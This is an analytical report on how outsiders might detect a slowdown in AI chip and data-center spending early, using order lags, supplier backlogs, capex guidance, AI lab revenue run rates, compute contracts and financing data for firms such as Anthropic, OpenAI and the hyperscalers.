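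Christiano and Todd argue that real projects start more slowly, with a long planning phase that costs little. In one survey they cite, projects took 22 months on average, and the first 7 were spent on planning. In another, each of 25 projects had spent less than 5% of its budget after three months. If buyers in the example paid nothing in the first quarter and a third in each of the next three, spending would rise from 90 to 100 just after the cut.

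Nobody has published such weights for AI chips, but Condon estimated them for older industries. Appropriations in neighboring quarters are too similar for ordinary regression to separate their effects reliably, so Condon made the weights follow a smooth curve. *Almon Lag* (Waud, 2018) credits this technique to the economist Shirley Almon. Between 1953 and 1966, companies in five heavy industries, including steel and chemicals, spent about 5% of an appropriation in the quarter they approved it. The share spent per quarter rose to 19% three quarters later and then fell.

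After 1967 the pattern had two peaks, which Condon attributed to early spending on equipment and delayed spending on buildings. The average lag in these industries grew from 3.1 quarters to 5.5, partly because of new pollution rules. The timing of AI spending could shift in the same way if, for example, permits or power became harder to get, and an outsider would have trouble telling this from a change in orders.

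### Backlogs, cancellations and guidance

The example assumes that suppliers can fill every order on time. *Nvidia demand nearly doubles as supply meets only 70%* (Chen, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's supply covered only about 70% of demand in August 2026. Demand could therefore fall by 30%, as much as orders fall in the example, before NVIDIA had to ship fewer chips than it could make.

Unfilled orders lengthen the delay further. A supplier that can ship 100 units a quarter but receives orders for 140 will have a backlog of 160 after a year. If orders then drop to 80 a quarter, it can keep shipping 100 for two more years by working through the backlog, and its customers' spending will stay level throughout.

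Orders for US capital goods peaked in early 1951, during the Korean War, when suppliers had heavy backlogs. Zarnowitz found that spending peaked ten quarters later. The sharp rise and fall in orders barely showed in spending. Likewise, a drop in chip orders during a shortage might not reduce capex if orders recovered before the backlog ran out.

NVIDIA's finance chief, Colette Kress, expects supply to remain the bottleneck through at least the financial year ending in January 2028, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Expects 70% Fiscal 2028 Revenue Growth as Supply Limits Persist*. If Kress is right, NVIDIA's sales in 2027 will mostly reflect how much its suppliers can make, so outsiders will learn little from them about whether demand has started to fall.

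Cancellations make spending cuts show up sooner. If the imaginary supplier's customers cancelled all 160 units of the backlog, shipments would immediately fall to 80. Such cancellations are a real possibility when customers have ordered extra units to secure a place in the queue.

Cancellation rights would also speed up the fall in spending in the main example. Suppose that in January 2027 buyers reduced new orders and cancelled 30% of all earlier orders due from April onward. Spending would drop from 93 to 71.4 in April to June. Outsiders would see the drop in late July, three months sooner than without cancellations, and it would be 23% instead of 4%.

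It is uncertain how readily companies would cancel planned projects. Koeva Brooks found that only 9% of companies delayed or abandoned a plant once they had scheduled it. Zarnowitz found that manufacturers cancelled more appropriations near the low points of 1954 and 1958, but not enough to change when the totals turned. Companies have more reason to finish a project that is nearly complete, and *K Wasn't Built in a Day* (Fernandes and Rigato, 2025) concludes that higher interest rates slow investment less when many projects are at that stage. These findings concern factories and general equipment. Chip purchases should be easier to slow, as Microsoft's finance chief pointed out, unless a contract prevents it.

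Outsiders can also learn of a cut early if the company lowers its guidance. If orders in the example had kept rising by 10 a quarter, spending in 2027 would have been 432. With the cut, it is 370, or 14% less. A company that had forecast 432 would know this well before year-end. If it lowered the forecast with its first-quarter results in late April, outsiders would learn of the cut six months before the first reported dip. But management may prefer to wait, hoping that orders recover. Guidance can also fall for unrelated reasons, as Microsoft's did in July 2026 when the company changed its accounting.

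### How well plans have predicted spending

Evidence from the whole US economy supports using companies' plans as an early signal. A government survey used to ask companies at the start of each year how much they intended to invest. *Investment Plans and Stock Returns* (Lamont, 2000) found that the answers explained more than three-quarters of the variation in annual investment growth (from 1948 to 1993, according to the working paper).

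This is stronger evidence than it may seem, because growth in spending is harder to predict than its level. Zarnowitz found that between 1949 and 1961, the previous quarter's spending alone explained 95% of the variation in quarterly spending, almost as much as companies' forecasts for the next quarter, which explained 96%. Orders from two quarters earlier explained only 84%.

The timing of peaks and troughs is a better test for anyone looking for a slowdown, and orders did well by that measure. At four of the five turns between 1954 and 1961, spending turned two or three quarters after orders, and at the fifth they turned together. In 1953, much as in the example, equipment spending rose slightly for two quarters while machinery orders were already falling steeply.

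Forecast totals deserve less confidence when only a few companies do most of the spending. Individual companies in the old surveys often missed their own forecasts widely, and the totals were accurate partly because these errors cancelled out. With five hyperscalers, one company's change of plan can move the total. However, Zarnowitz reports that large companies forecast their spending better than small ones.

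Companies also tended to invest more than they had planned when sales beat expectations, and less when sales disappointed. For US manufacturing as a whole, the correlation between sales surprises and departures from investment plans was 0.88 from 1948 to 1956. Lamont likewise found that investment exceeded plans when profits were high. If hyperscalers behave the same way, disappointing AI revenue would come before a cut in guidance, so revenue is worth watching even though it is less closely tied to chip orders.

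### Leads and publication delays

Official statistics sometimes come out too late to be useful to outsiders. Carpinelli and colleagues' paper, dated January 19, 2026, included data on US construction spending only up to August 2025, after a government shutdown had delayed official releases. Taiwanese companies such as TSMC, by contrast, publish their monthly sales about ten days after the month ends.

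The table estimates how much earlier each series could show a cut than reported capex would. The inferred leads are counted back from late October 2027, when outsiders would learn of the first dip in the main example, using the stage durations above. They assume that the cut reaches suppliers promptly. During a shortage, sales by TSMC, NVIDIA and the server makers could lose their entire lead, because these companies would keep shipping all they could make. Reservations, commitments and guidance should keep more of their lead.

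| Series | Frequency | Publication delay | Expected lead over reported capex | Measured or inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI lab revenue | Irregular | Days to months | Perhaps 6 months or more | Inferred, very uncertain |
| Cloud companies' contract backlog | Quarterly | About 4 weeks | 6 months or more | Inferred |
| Packaging and memory reservations | Irregular | Days to months | 6–9 months | Inferred |
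| US capital goods orders, all industries | Monthly | 4–5 weeks | 6–8 months | Measured on US data, mostly from the 1950s |
| Hyperscalers' capex guidance | Quarterly | Comes with results | About 6 months | Measured for US companies' next-quarter forecasts; inferred for annual guidance |
| NVIDIA's supply commitments | Quarterly | About 4 weeks | Up to 5 months | Inferred |
| NVIDIA's sales forecast | Quarterly | Comes with results | 2–5 months | Inferred |
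| TSMC's sales | Monthly | About 10 days | 2–4 months | Inferred |
| Taiwanese server makers' sales | Monthly | About 10 days | 1–2 months | Inferred |
| NVIDIA's reported sales | Quarterly | 3–4 weeks | 0–2 months | Inferred |
| US data center construction spending | Monthly | About 5 weeks, but nearly 5 months in January 2026 | Little or none for chips | Inferred |
| Hyperscalers' reported capex | Quarterly | About 4 weeks | 0 | Baseline |

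## Reading AI lab revenue run rates

Revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic might weaken months before any hyperscaler reports lower spending, because the labs pay for much of their compute with money from customers. Most news about that revenue gives a run rate, which is revenue over a short recent period scaled up to a year. Run rates are easy to misread. On September 29, 2026, the press reported that OpenAI's was almost $70 billion, and nine days later that it was $50 billion, although OpenAI's sales had not fallen.

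### How to calculate a run rate

A company that earned $2 billion last month has a run rate of $24 billion. "Annualized revenue" and "annual recurring revenue" (ARR) usually mean the same thing. Accounting rules do not define "run rate", so each company chooses its own method. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that companies may scale up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day. Some companies annualize bookings (new orders) instead of revenue, according to *Anthropic's S-1* by Augment.

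Anthropic had to explain its method when it prepared to list its shares. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the disclosure document for the listing, became public on October 26, and the company updated it in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) describes the calculation, which annualizes usage charges over a rolling 28 days and subscription charges over one month. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the exact formula, which Reuters Breakingviews had published in May from an unnamed source:

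*Run rate* = 13 × (usage charges over the last 28 days) + 12 × (subscription charges over one month)

For example, usage charges of $5 billion and subscriptions of $1.33 billion would give a run rate of 13 × 5 + 12 × 1.33, or about $81 billion. These inputs are invented, but the total matches Anthropic's run rate on October 31. A 28-day window always contains four Saturdays and four Sundays, which matters if business customers use Claude less on those days. Calendar months are less consistent, since March has 11% more days than February.

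Anthropic cautions that the figure relies on internal data that nobody outside the company has verified, and that it is neither revenue under US accounting rules (GAAP) nor a forecast.

Run rates based on shorter windows are riskier. Suppose an advertising business normally takes in $5 million a day but $15 million on Black Friday, the big shopping day in late November. Annualizing a single day's revenue would give a run rate of $1.8 billion on an ordinary day and $5.5 billion on Black Friday. The Black Friday figure would be triple October's, but most of the increase would disappear by the following week.

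A run rate is also much higher than annual revenue when a company is growing quickly. Anthropic's was $4 billion in July 2025, according to Fortune (2026), and about $9 billion by December. Its revenue for all of 2025 was only about $4.6 billion, according to 董's *万亿估值背后的“数字口径游戏*, a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Both figures can be right, because most of the year's sales came before the run rate reached $9 billion.

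### Anthropic's growth in 2026

Anthropic often gave its run rate when it announced funding or partnerships. Willison collected several of these statements, including $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, and Augment also lists $14 billion from February. The $65 billion for the end of July comes from press reports such as International Business Times' *Anthropic Revenue Run Rate Hits $65 Billion* (2026). The last figure is from the November filing.

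| Date | Run rate | Average monthly growth since the previous figure |
|---|---|---|
| End of December 2025 | about $9bn | |
| Mid-February 2026 | $14bn | 37% |
| Early April | over $30bn | 55% |
| May | over $47bn | 28–42% |
| End of July | $65bn | 14–18% |
| October 31 | $81bn | 8% |

The growth rates are approximate because Anthropic did not always date its figures. In late May it said its run rate had crossed $47 billion "earlier this month". Growth to the end of July was about 18% a month if the $47 billion is dated to the end of May, or 14% if it is dated to the middle. Either way, growth then slowed to just under 8% a month. The monthly increase in dollars also fell, from at least $7 billion between May and July to about $5 billion between July and October. Growth of 8% a month would still multiply revenue by about 2.5 in a year.

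These figures can be checked against Anthropic's quarterly revenue. According to Sacra, the filing reports $4.7 billion for the first quarter, $11.6 billion for the second and $17.0 billion for the third. A run rate divided by 12 is roughly one month's revenue, so $65 billion at the end of July means about $5.4 billion for that month. If the run rate had then risen steadily to $81 billion, revenue would have been $5.8 billion in August and $6.3 billion in September. That would bring the quarter to $17.5 billion, about 3% more than the $17.0 billion Anthropic reported.

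The small difference suggests that growth was uneven. To match the reported $17.0 billion, the run rate would have had to grow by only about 4% a month in August and September, and then by about 15% in October. This inference is rough because the July figure is a rounded number from the press, but it fits other accounts. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) describes a "startling one-month surge" in the November filing. In late October, *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) had said that growth slowed in the third quarter and would probably pick up in the fourth. The July and October figures alone do not show the slowdown or the recovery.

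The same check can expose a wrong figure, such as a $100 billion run rate for Anthropic at the end of September. If that were right, Anthropic's third-quarter revenue would have been about $20.5 billion, a fifth more than it reported, and its run rate would have had to fall by $19 billion in October. A reader might have gathered the figure from talk of a $100 billion AI business, but it fits Anthropic and OpenAI combined. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts their combined run rate at $105 billion in August, up from $30 billion at the start of the year.

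Year-over-year comparisons almost completely hide a slowdown like Anthropic's. The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026) compares third-quarter revenue of $17 billion with $1.4 billion a year earlier. But revenue grew 144% from the first quarter to the second and only 47% from the second to the third. The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO* reports that Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, briefed major shareholders in October partly to calm their concerns about slower growth.

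Periods are also easy to mix up. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) gives revenue for the first half of 2026, while the almost identical $17 billion figure covers the third quarter alone.

### Gross revenue, net revenue and OpenAI's $20 billion

Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that OpenAI's run rate was almost $70 billion, that it had grown by more than 70% since the start of July, and that sales to businesses had more than doubled. On October 8, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, corrected the figure to $50 billion. The $70 billion came from an attempt to restate OpenAI's sales by Anthropic's method, after OpenAI had shared information with investors who wanted a direct comparison between the two companies.

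Anthropic and OpenAI record revenue from sales through cloud companies differently. Suppose a customer pays Amazon $100 to use an AI model, and Amazon keeps $20. Under gross accounting, the lab records $100 of revenue and a $20 expense. Under net accounting, it records $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic uses the gross method, while OpenAI records only its own share of certain partner sales. Both methods comply with US accounting rules, under which the choice depends on factors such as who controls the customer relationship and who is responsible for delivering the product.

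The choice can affect growth as well as the level of revenue. In this example, cloud companies keep 20% of what they sell, and customers move from buying directly to buying through them:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' direct purchases from the lab | $100m | $50m |
| Customers' purchases through cloud companies | $100m | $150m |
| Cloud companies' share | $20m | $30m |
| Gross revenue | $200m | $200m |
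| Net revenue | $180m | $170m |

Customers spend $200 million in each year and presumably use about the same amount of compute, yet net revenue falls by 6%. Gross revenue is therefore the better guide to demand for AI. Net revenue is closer to what the lab has left to cover its own costs.

Outsiders can only roughly convert one lab's figures to the other's method. Investors who tried concluded that they had too little information to do it accurately, according to 董. The news site that carried 董's article also reported that Amazon and Google accounted for 47% of Anthropic's revenue and took 16 cents of each dollar. If the 16 cents applies only to sales through Amazon and Google, Anthropic's $81 billion would be about $75 billion net. If it applies to all of Anthropic's revenue, the net figure would be about $68 billion. Anthropic was probably ahead of OpenAI by either method in the autumn,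 but by much more on net figures ($68–75 billion against $50 billion) than on gross ones ($81 billion against $70 billion).

You and Bye's combined $105 billion mixes the two methods by adding $65 billion of Anthropic's gross revenue to about $40 billion of OpenAI's net revenue. Headlines about Anthropic overtaking OpenAI mix them too. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved ahead in the second quarter. Accounting alone probably doesn't explain the gap. OpenAI's revenue that quarter was about $6.7 billion, and raising it by the same 40% that separates $50 billion from $70 billion gives $9.4 billion, still below Anthropic's $11.6 billion.

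Differences in how labs count revenue matter less when an analyst follows one lab over time. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University whom 董 quotes, accepts either method as long as a company applies it consistently. The trouble in October came from comparing a gross figure with a net one. Technology shares fell that week, partly because investors took the lower number as a sign of slower growth.

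OpenAI's quarterly revenue is consistent with a run rate of $50 billion at the end of the third quarter, but not $70 billion. Revenue rose by nearly 50% to $10 billion that quarter, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. If the run rate climbed by 70% during the quarter to reach $50 billion, it would have started at about $29 billion and averaged $39 billion, bringing in $9.7 billion over three months. If it had reached $70 billion instead, revenue would have been about $13.6 billion.

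### OpenAI's flat autumn

OpenAI's run rate then held at about $50 billion for the two months through the end of November, and fourth-quarter sales were running nearly 20% below the company's projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Several outlets carried the story in early December, but they all seem to rely on one *Wall Street Journal* report with anonymous sources, so they do not confirm one another.

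The reported shortfall is at least plausible. 董 relays that in October OpenAI expected its run rate to approach $70 billion by the end of the year. Steady growth from $50 billion to $70 billion over three months would have brought the run rate to about $63 billion at the end of November, and $50 billion is 20% below that. This $70 billion was a target for December, unlike the $70 billion in September's headlines, which was a gross figure for a run rate OpenAI had already reached.

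OpenAI's method of calculating its run rate makes two flat months harder to interpret. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, explains that the company adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection of the coming year's usage based on recent data. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the run rate. If the projection assumes that usage will follow a trend instead of staying at its recent level, changing the assumed trend would change the run rate even if customers paid the same amount.

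The period of comparison also matters. OpenAI's run rate grew by about 70% from the start of July to the end of November, an average of 11% a month, but all of that growth came in the first three months. Two flat months after such a jump could be a pause, though they are still a warning because OpenAI had planned for growth to continue.

A run rate is loosely defined, but it can reveal a stall in sales a few months before quarterly revenue does. OpenAI's next quarterly revenue figure, for example, will probably look healthier than its run rate. If sales stayed at $50 billion a year after September, fourth-quarter revenue would still be $12.5 billion, 25% more than in the third quarter, because of growth during the summer.

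### Why revenue might stop growing

Revenue at one lab can flatten because customers want less AI, because they have moved to a competitor, because prices have fallen, or because the lab has too few chips to serve everyone. These causes affect chip orders very differently.

If a lab lowers its prices by 40% and customers use 67% more, its revenue stays the same, but it needs more computing power unless its models become more efficient at the same pace. A compute shortage can also hold revenue down while chip orders are rising, because the lab doesn't have the capacity to serve more demand.

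Analysts can tell these cases apart better with data on tokens, the fragments of text by which labs measure and price the use of their models. The table shows the pattern expected in each case.

| Cause | Revenue at other labs | Tokens processed | Price per token | Signs of shortage | Likely effect on chip orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak demand | Flat or slowing | Flat or falling everywhere | Steady or falling | None | Lower |
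| Lost market share | Rising | Falling or flat at this lab, rising elsewhere | Steady | None at this lab | Moves to competitors' suppliers |
| Price cuts | May also slow | Rising | Falling | Possible | Steady or higher |
| Too little compute | Rising where there is spare capacity | Close to this lab's limit | Steady or rising | Usage limits, urgent purchases of compute | Higher |

Rental prices for AI chips would also help, since a shortage should push them up.

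OpenAI's run rate was flat in October, and the evidence points mainly to lost market share. Forlini reports that early testers disliked GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model, and that Google's new Neon model was becoming more popular on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. If customers had been losing interest in AI generally, Anthropic's run rate should have stalled too, but it rose that month.

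Weak demand might still be part of the explanation. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Trails Its Own Q4 Revenue Target by 20% as GPT-6.2 Stumbles*, reports that both consumers and businesses spent less than OpenAI expected in October and November. OpenRouter data would reveal little about consumers, who mostly use ChatGPT directly. Anthropic's run rate for November would be a good test. If it was also flat, lost market share would be a much weaker explanation, unless Google's sales had jumped. Journalists attribute OpenAI's stall to GPT-6.2, and there is little sign that price cuts or a chip shortage caused it.

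Anthropic's slow August and September look more like a shortage of computing power. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to a loss of $567 million in the third. It spent $5 billion, nearly 30% of its revenue, on short-term compute. A lab probably wouldn't pay that much for capacity at short notice if its existing chips were idle. But some of that capacity may have gone to training new models instead of serving customers, which would make the spending weaker evidence that customers were waiting. Anthropic also disclosed that its agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, use more computing power than its other products, so its need for chips could grow faster than the number of people using Claude.

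Slower growth could also be a return to normal after an unusual surge. You and Bye suggest that coding agents crossed a threshold of usefulness in late 2025, much as chatbots did when ChatGPT appeared. OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold in 2023 and then tripled in 2024. A similar slowdown after the coding boom would not be surprising, and it could happen without demand falling. You and Bye also expect revenue to keep growing for a while even if models stopped improving, because many potential customers have yet to adopt them. Rising revenue is therefore weak evidence that the technology is still advancing.

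### How far revenue leads chip orders

A lab has to arrange compute before it can earn money from it, so it bases its orders on the revenue it expects. When compute is scarce, revenue growth partly reflects chips that a cloud company ordered a year or more earlier, so revenue lags behind orders. The useful signal is the difference between revenue and the lab's own forecast. Companies in the older surveys of US manufacturers also cut their investment plans when sales fell short of expectations.

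A small change in expected revenue can cause a large change in compute orders. Suppose a lab needs 50 cents of compute for each dollar of revenue and has a run rate of $50 billion, so it rents $25 billion of compute a year. If it expects revenue to double, it will arrange for another $25 billion a year. If it lowers its forecast from $100 billion to $75 billion, it needs only $12.5 billion more. The lab has halved its order for new compute, although its forecast fell by only a quarter and still implies 50% growth.

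OpenAI's 20% shortfall could have an effect like this if the company concludes that the shortfall will last, but several things could delay or weaken the effect. Both labs have signed long contracts for compute, and some of Anthropic's require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. Suppliers would keep building for those contracts while the labs negotiated fewer new ones. OpenAI can also afford to wait. Forlini reports that the company expects to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and, according to a person familiar with its finances, has $130 billion on its balance sheet. That would last almost three years at that rate, but the rate has been rising and investors have been slow to fill OpenAI's latest $20 billion funding round.

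Other buyers might take whatever capacity OpenAI gave up, because chips are scarce and the two labs use only a small part of the world's AI compute. According to an estimate that You and Bye cite, the whole generative AI market is worth almost $200 billion a year, about twice what the two labs were earning in August. A stall at one lab is therefore weak evidence of a stall in the rest of the market.

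A revenue disappointment at an AI lab would probably show up in hyperscalers' reported capital spending six months to well over a year later, if at all. The lag would be shorter if the lab quickly dropped plans it had not yet signed contracts for, and longer if it had to wait for existing contracts to run down. Nobody has measured this lag, because no large AI lab has yet had a lasting fall in revenue.

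Share prices react much faster. On December 4, after the report about OpenAI, CoreWeave's shares fell by 12% and NVIDIA's by 8%. NVIDIA's fall is hard to interpret because its chief executive had testified at a Senate hearing the day before. A lower share price can make it harder for a company like CoreWeave to raise money for chips, so a disappointing revenue report might reduce chip orders before the lab itself changes its plans.

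## Checking the contracts and financing behind the spending

Cloud companies can keep ordering chips after a lab's revenue disappoints, as long as the lab has signed a long contract and lenders will still finance construction. Outsiders can therefore use contracts and credit to judge how long the buildout could continue if revenue stays weak. The publicly reported contract totals are very large, but some contracts are much easier to leave than others.

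### Contract backlog

A cloud company's contract backlog is the value of services customers have contracted for but not yet received. Companies report it every quarter as "remaining performance obligations" and record it as revenue only as they deliver the capacity.

AWS's backlog grew 17% in one quarter, from $496 billion to about $578 billion at the end of September 2026. The earlier figure comes from Chen (2026), *AWS backlog reaches US$496 billion; Amazon to double power capacity by end-2027*, and the later one from Sean (2026), *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

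A backlog can keep growing long after new business has weakened:

*Backlog at the end* = *backlog at the start* + *new contracts* – *deliveries* – *cancellations*

The quarterly change in a cloud company's backlog is a better early signal than the total, which can keep rising after new contracts fall. Suppose a company starts with a backlog of $500 billion, delivers $30 billion of services each quarter and signs $110 billion of new contracts in the first. Its backlog rises by $80 billion. If new contracts fall by 60% the next quarter, to $44 billion, the backlog still rises by $14 billion to a record. A single contract can distort the quarterly change, however. Anthropic's contract with Amazon, signed in April, is worth at least $110 billion, more than AWS's backlog grew in the third quarter.

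That contract alone equals about 19% of the AWS backlog. Other cloud companies have depended even more on one lab. Microsoft put its backlog at $625 billion at the end of 2025 and attributed about 45% of it to OpenAI. Oracle reported $523 billion a month earlier, and press reports valued its contract with OpenAI at $300 billion, which would be more than half. Google's cloud backlog was about $240 billion at the end of 2025, before Anthropic agreed to pay Google at least $121 billion. These older figures are a poor guide to current backlogs, but they show how heavily the cloud companies came to rely on two customers.

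### Why two customers are weaker evidence than a hundred

Two cloud companies could have equal backlogs, one spread evenly over 100 customers and the other over two. If each customer has a 10% chance of failing to pay, independently of the rest, both companies would lose 10% of their backlog on average. The first has almost no chance of losing half of it, but the second has a 19% chance of losing at least half. If the same event would ruin both of the second company's customers, its chance of losing the whole backlog rises from 1% to 10%.

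OpenAI and Anthropic share some risks. They sell similar products, so a fall in the price of AI services would hurt both, and they raise money from investors who could lose interest in AI generally. But they also compete, so one can gain customers that the other loses. OpenAI's flat autumn seems to have come partly from customers moving elsewhere, and a cloud company that served both labs would have lost less than one that served only OpenAI.

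Several suppliers' backlogs can also depend on the same lab. Cerebras, which designs AI chips, has more than $20 billion of OpenAI orders in its backlog, according to *Bloomberg Intelligence Slashes Neocloud Spending Outlook 40%* (Prior, 2026). Backlogs at Cerebras, Microsoft and Oracle could all rise because OpenAI decided to expand, so the three increases may not be independent signs of demand. Adding suppliers' backlogs together can also count the same capacity twice, as adding up capex can, if Microsoft rents chips from a neocloud to serve OpenAI.

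### Anthropic's $900.9 billion by due date

Anthropic's stock-market filing is the best source on such contracts from the buyer's side. By November 10, the company had signed purchase commitments and leases worth $900.9 billion, nearly all for computing. The table shows yearly averages calculated from the schedule in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026).

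| Period | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2026 to September 2027 | $70.7bn | $71bn |
| October 2027 to December 2030 | $380.9bn | $117bn |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $449bn | $30bn |

Half of the total falls after 2030 and has little bearing on chip orders in the next few years. But the $70.7 billion contracted for the first year is roughly 80% more than Anthropic's recent rate of spending. According to Sean, Anthropic spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or about $39 billion a year.

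Payments are heaviest between late 2027 and 2030. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 58 cents on compute for every dollar of revenue. At that ratio, it would need about $200 billion of annual revenue, two and a half times its October run rate, to support $117 billion of compute a year. Revenue would have to grow by about 43% a year to reach that level by spring 2029, the middle of the period.

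Anthropic could probably meet the early payments even if growth stalled. Sean counts $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments, plus $14.8 billion of unused credit. Together, these would cover the first year's commitments about twice. Anthropic also planned to raise up to $64 billion by listing its shares and another $26 billion in a separate placement.

### Which contracts Anthropic could leave

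A take-or-pay contract requires the customer to pay for agreed capacity even if the capacity goes unused. The terms for Google, Amazon and Microsoft in this table come from Sean. SpaceX rents out AI data centers, and Willison (2026) quotes the SpaceX terms from the company's listing document.

| Supplier | Anthropic's commitment | Period | How Anthropic could pay less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
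| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the problem |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | November 2026 to June 2033 | If Microsoft breaches the contract, or for capacity it has not delivered |
| SpaceX (terms in May 2026) | $1.25bn a month | To May 2029 | Either side can leave on 90 days' notice |

Anthropic's payments to SpaceX would total about $45 billion over three years. But if Anthropic could leave on 90 days' notice, only about $3.75 billion of that, or 8%, was committed at any time. SpaceX could leave too, for example to use the chips for its own models.

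Anthropic's deal with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, has probably changed since May. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts Anthropic's October pledges to Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and SpaceXAI at $389.9 billion or more. Subtracting the minimums for the first three companies leaves about $120 billion for SpaceXAI, well over twice the $45 billion in the May terms.

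Anthropic and SpaceX may also have removed or postponed the 90-day exit from their contract. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reveals US$ 895.4 billion in AI commitments* (2026) describes an earlier version of the filing, in which $213.8 billion of the commitments, or 24%, came with termination rights or unmet conditions. Only $4.3 billion of that fell within the first 12 months, while the SpaceX contract alone would come to $15 billion in a year at $1.25 billion a month.

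The unmet conditions mostly concern suppliers, some of which still need financing, sites or permits. Anthropic's commitments could therefore shrink even if Anthropic wanted every chip. They could also prove larger than reported, because the filing leaves out another $150–175 billion of expected payments under agreements without a fixed value.

If demand weakened, Anthropic would probably cut its short-term rentals first. Rijo quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its long contracts. Short-term rentals made up about half of its compute bill in the third quarter, so that half could fall fairly quickly, despite the take-or-pay contracts. The companies that rent out chips at short notice would see the drop in demand first, and rental prices might fall before any cloud company's backlog did.

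Anthropic's own customers have made much weaker commitments. Kahn reports that about 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and that many can cut back or leave with little or no notice. Its backlog of customer contracts was only $10.8 billion in June. A take-or-pay contract protects a cloud company much less when a lab runs out of money than when it changes its mind about how much compute it wants.

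### How cautious were the commitments?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has argued that the company leaves itself a margin of safety. He said in December 2025 that it planned its commitments around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat nine times out of ten. Anthropic could be unable to pay if it committed to too much capacity, but it would lose customers to competitors if it committed to too little.

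The figures partly support this argument. Growth of 43% a year would be far slower than the roughly 150% a year that Anthropic's recent pace implies. Customers also covered most of Anthropic's costs in the third quarter, so investors were not paying for most of the compute it used. Its operating loss of $567 million included $2.0 billion of non-cash charges related to matching donations. Without those charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion.

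However, Amodei was speaking before Anthropic signed its current contracts with Google and Amazon, and the company may have become less cautious since. Its revenue per dollar of compute fell from about $2.10 in the second quarter to $1.70 in the third. Expensive short-term rentals explain part of the fall, so it may reverse as cheaper long-term capacity arrives. If the ratio kept falling, Anthropic would need more revenue than the estimate above to support the same contracts.

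### Suppliers that fund their customers

Some of the money behind these contracts comes from the companies that receive it, an arrangement called circular financing. If a cloud company invests $10 billion in a lab and the lab spends it on that company's services, the cloud company reports $10 billion of revenue and orders more chips, although nobody outside the two companies has paid for anything.

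Cape Fear Advisors finds several such links in Amazon's accounts. Amazon has invested $8 billion in Anthropic through convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares, and has an option to invest up to $5 billion more. It has also offered Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon delivers compute.

The documents attached to Anthropic's filing show larger sums. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, reports that $42 billion of notes from Broadcom, which helps design Google's AI chips, cover rent on chips that Anthropic uses. The notes carry 9% interest, which is added to the debt instead of paid in cash. If Anthropic borrowed the full amount at once and paid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

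Google can also make $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic depend on revenue targets. Anthropic might then lose that funding just when its sales are weak, which could turn a modest disappointment into a larger one. A missed revenue target would therefore be a financing risk too.

Amazon's investments and option, Broadcom's notes and Google's conditional funding total $85 billion, about 19% of the $451.6 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend by the end of 2030. This sum is rough because it leaves out Amazon's credit facility and any funding from other suppliers, but it suggests that most of the money will have to come from customers and outside investors.

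Contracts that depend on a supplier's money are weaker evidence of demand than contracts a lab can pay for from its own sales. Supplier funding doesn't prove that demand is weak, though, because Broadcom may be willing to wait for payment from a customer that is growing quickly.

### Capital spending against cash flow

The hyperscalers once paid for data centers easily from operating cash flow, the cash their businesses produced. Epoch AI compared operating cash flow with cash capex at the five largest hyperscalers from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. Capex grew by about 70% a year and operating cash flow by about 23%. If those trends continued, capex would overtake operating cash flow around the third quarter of 2026, bringing the companies' combined free cash flow to zero.

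At these rates, the ratio of capex to cash flow rises by about 38% a year (1.70 ÷ 1.23 = 1.38). If the trend has capex reaching the level of cash flow in the third quarter, it implies that capex is about 85% of cash flow in the first quarter and about 62% a year before that.

The date is approximate. Fitting the cash flow trend from a different starting quarter puts the crossing anywhere from the second to the fourth quarter of 2026. Adjusting for seasonal patterns, such as Amazon collecting a lot of its cash around Christmas, delays it by about a quarter.

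On Epoch AI's trends, the companies' spending would exceed their cash flow at very different times. Oracle's already did, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet would follow in early 2027, Meta in the third quarter of 2027 and Microsoft in 2028.

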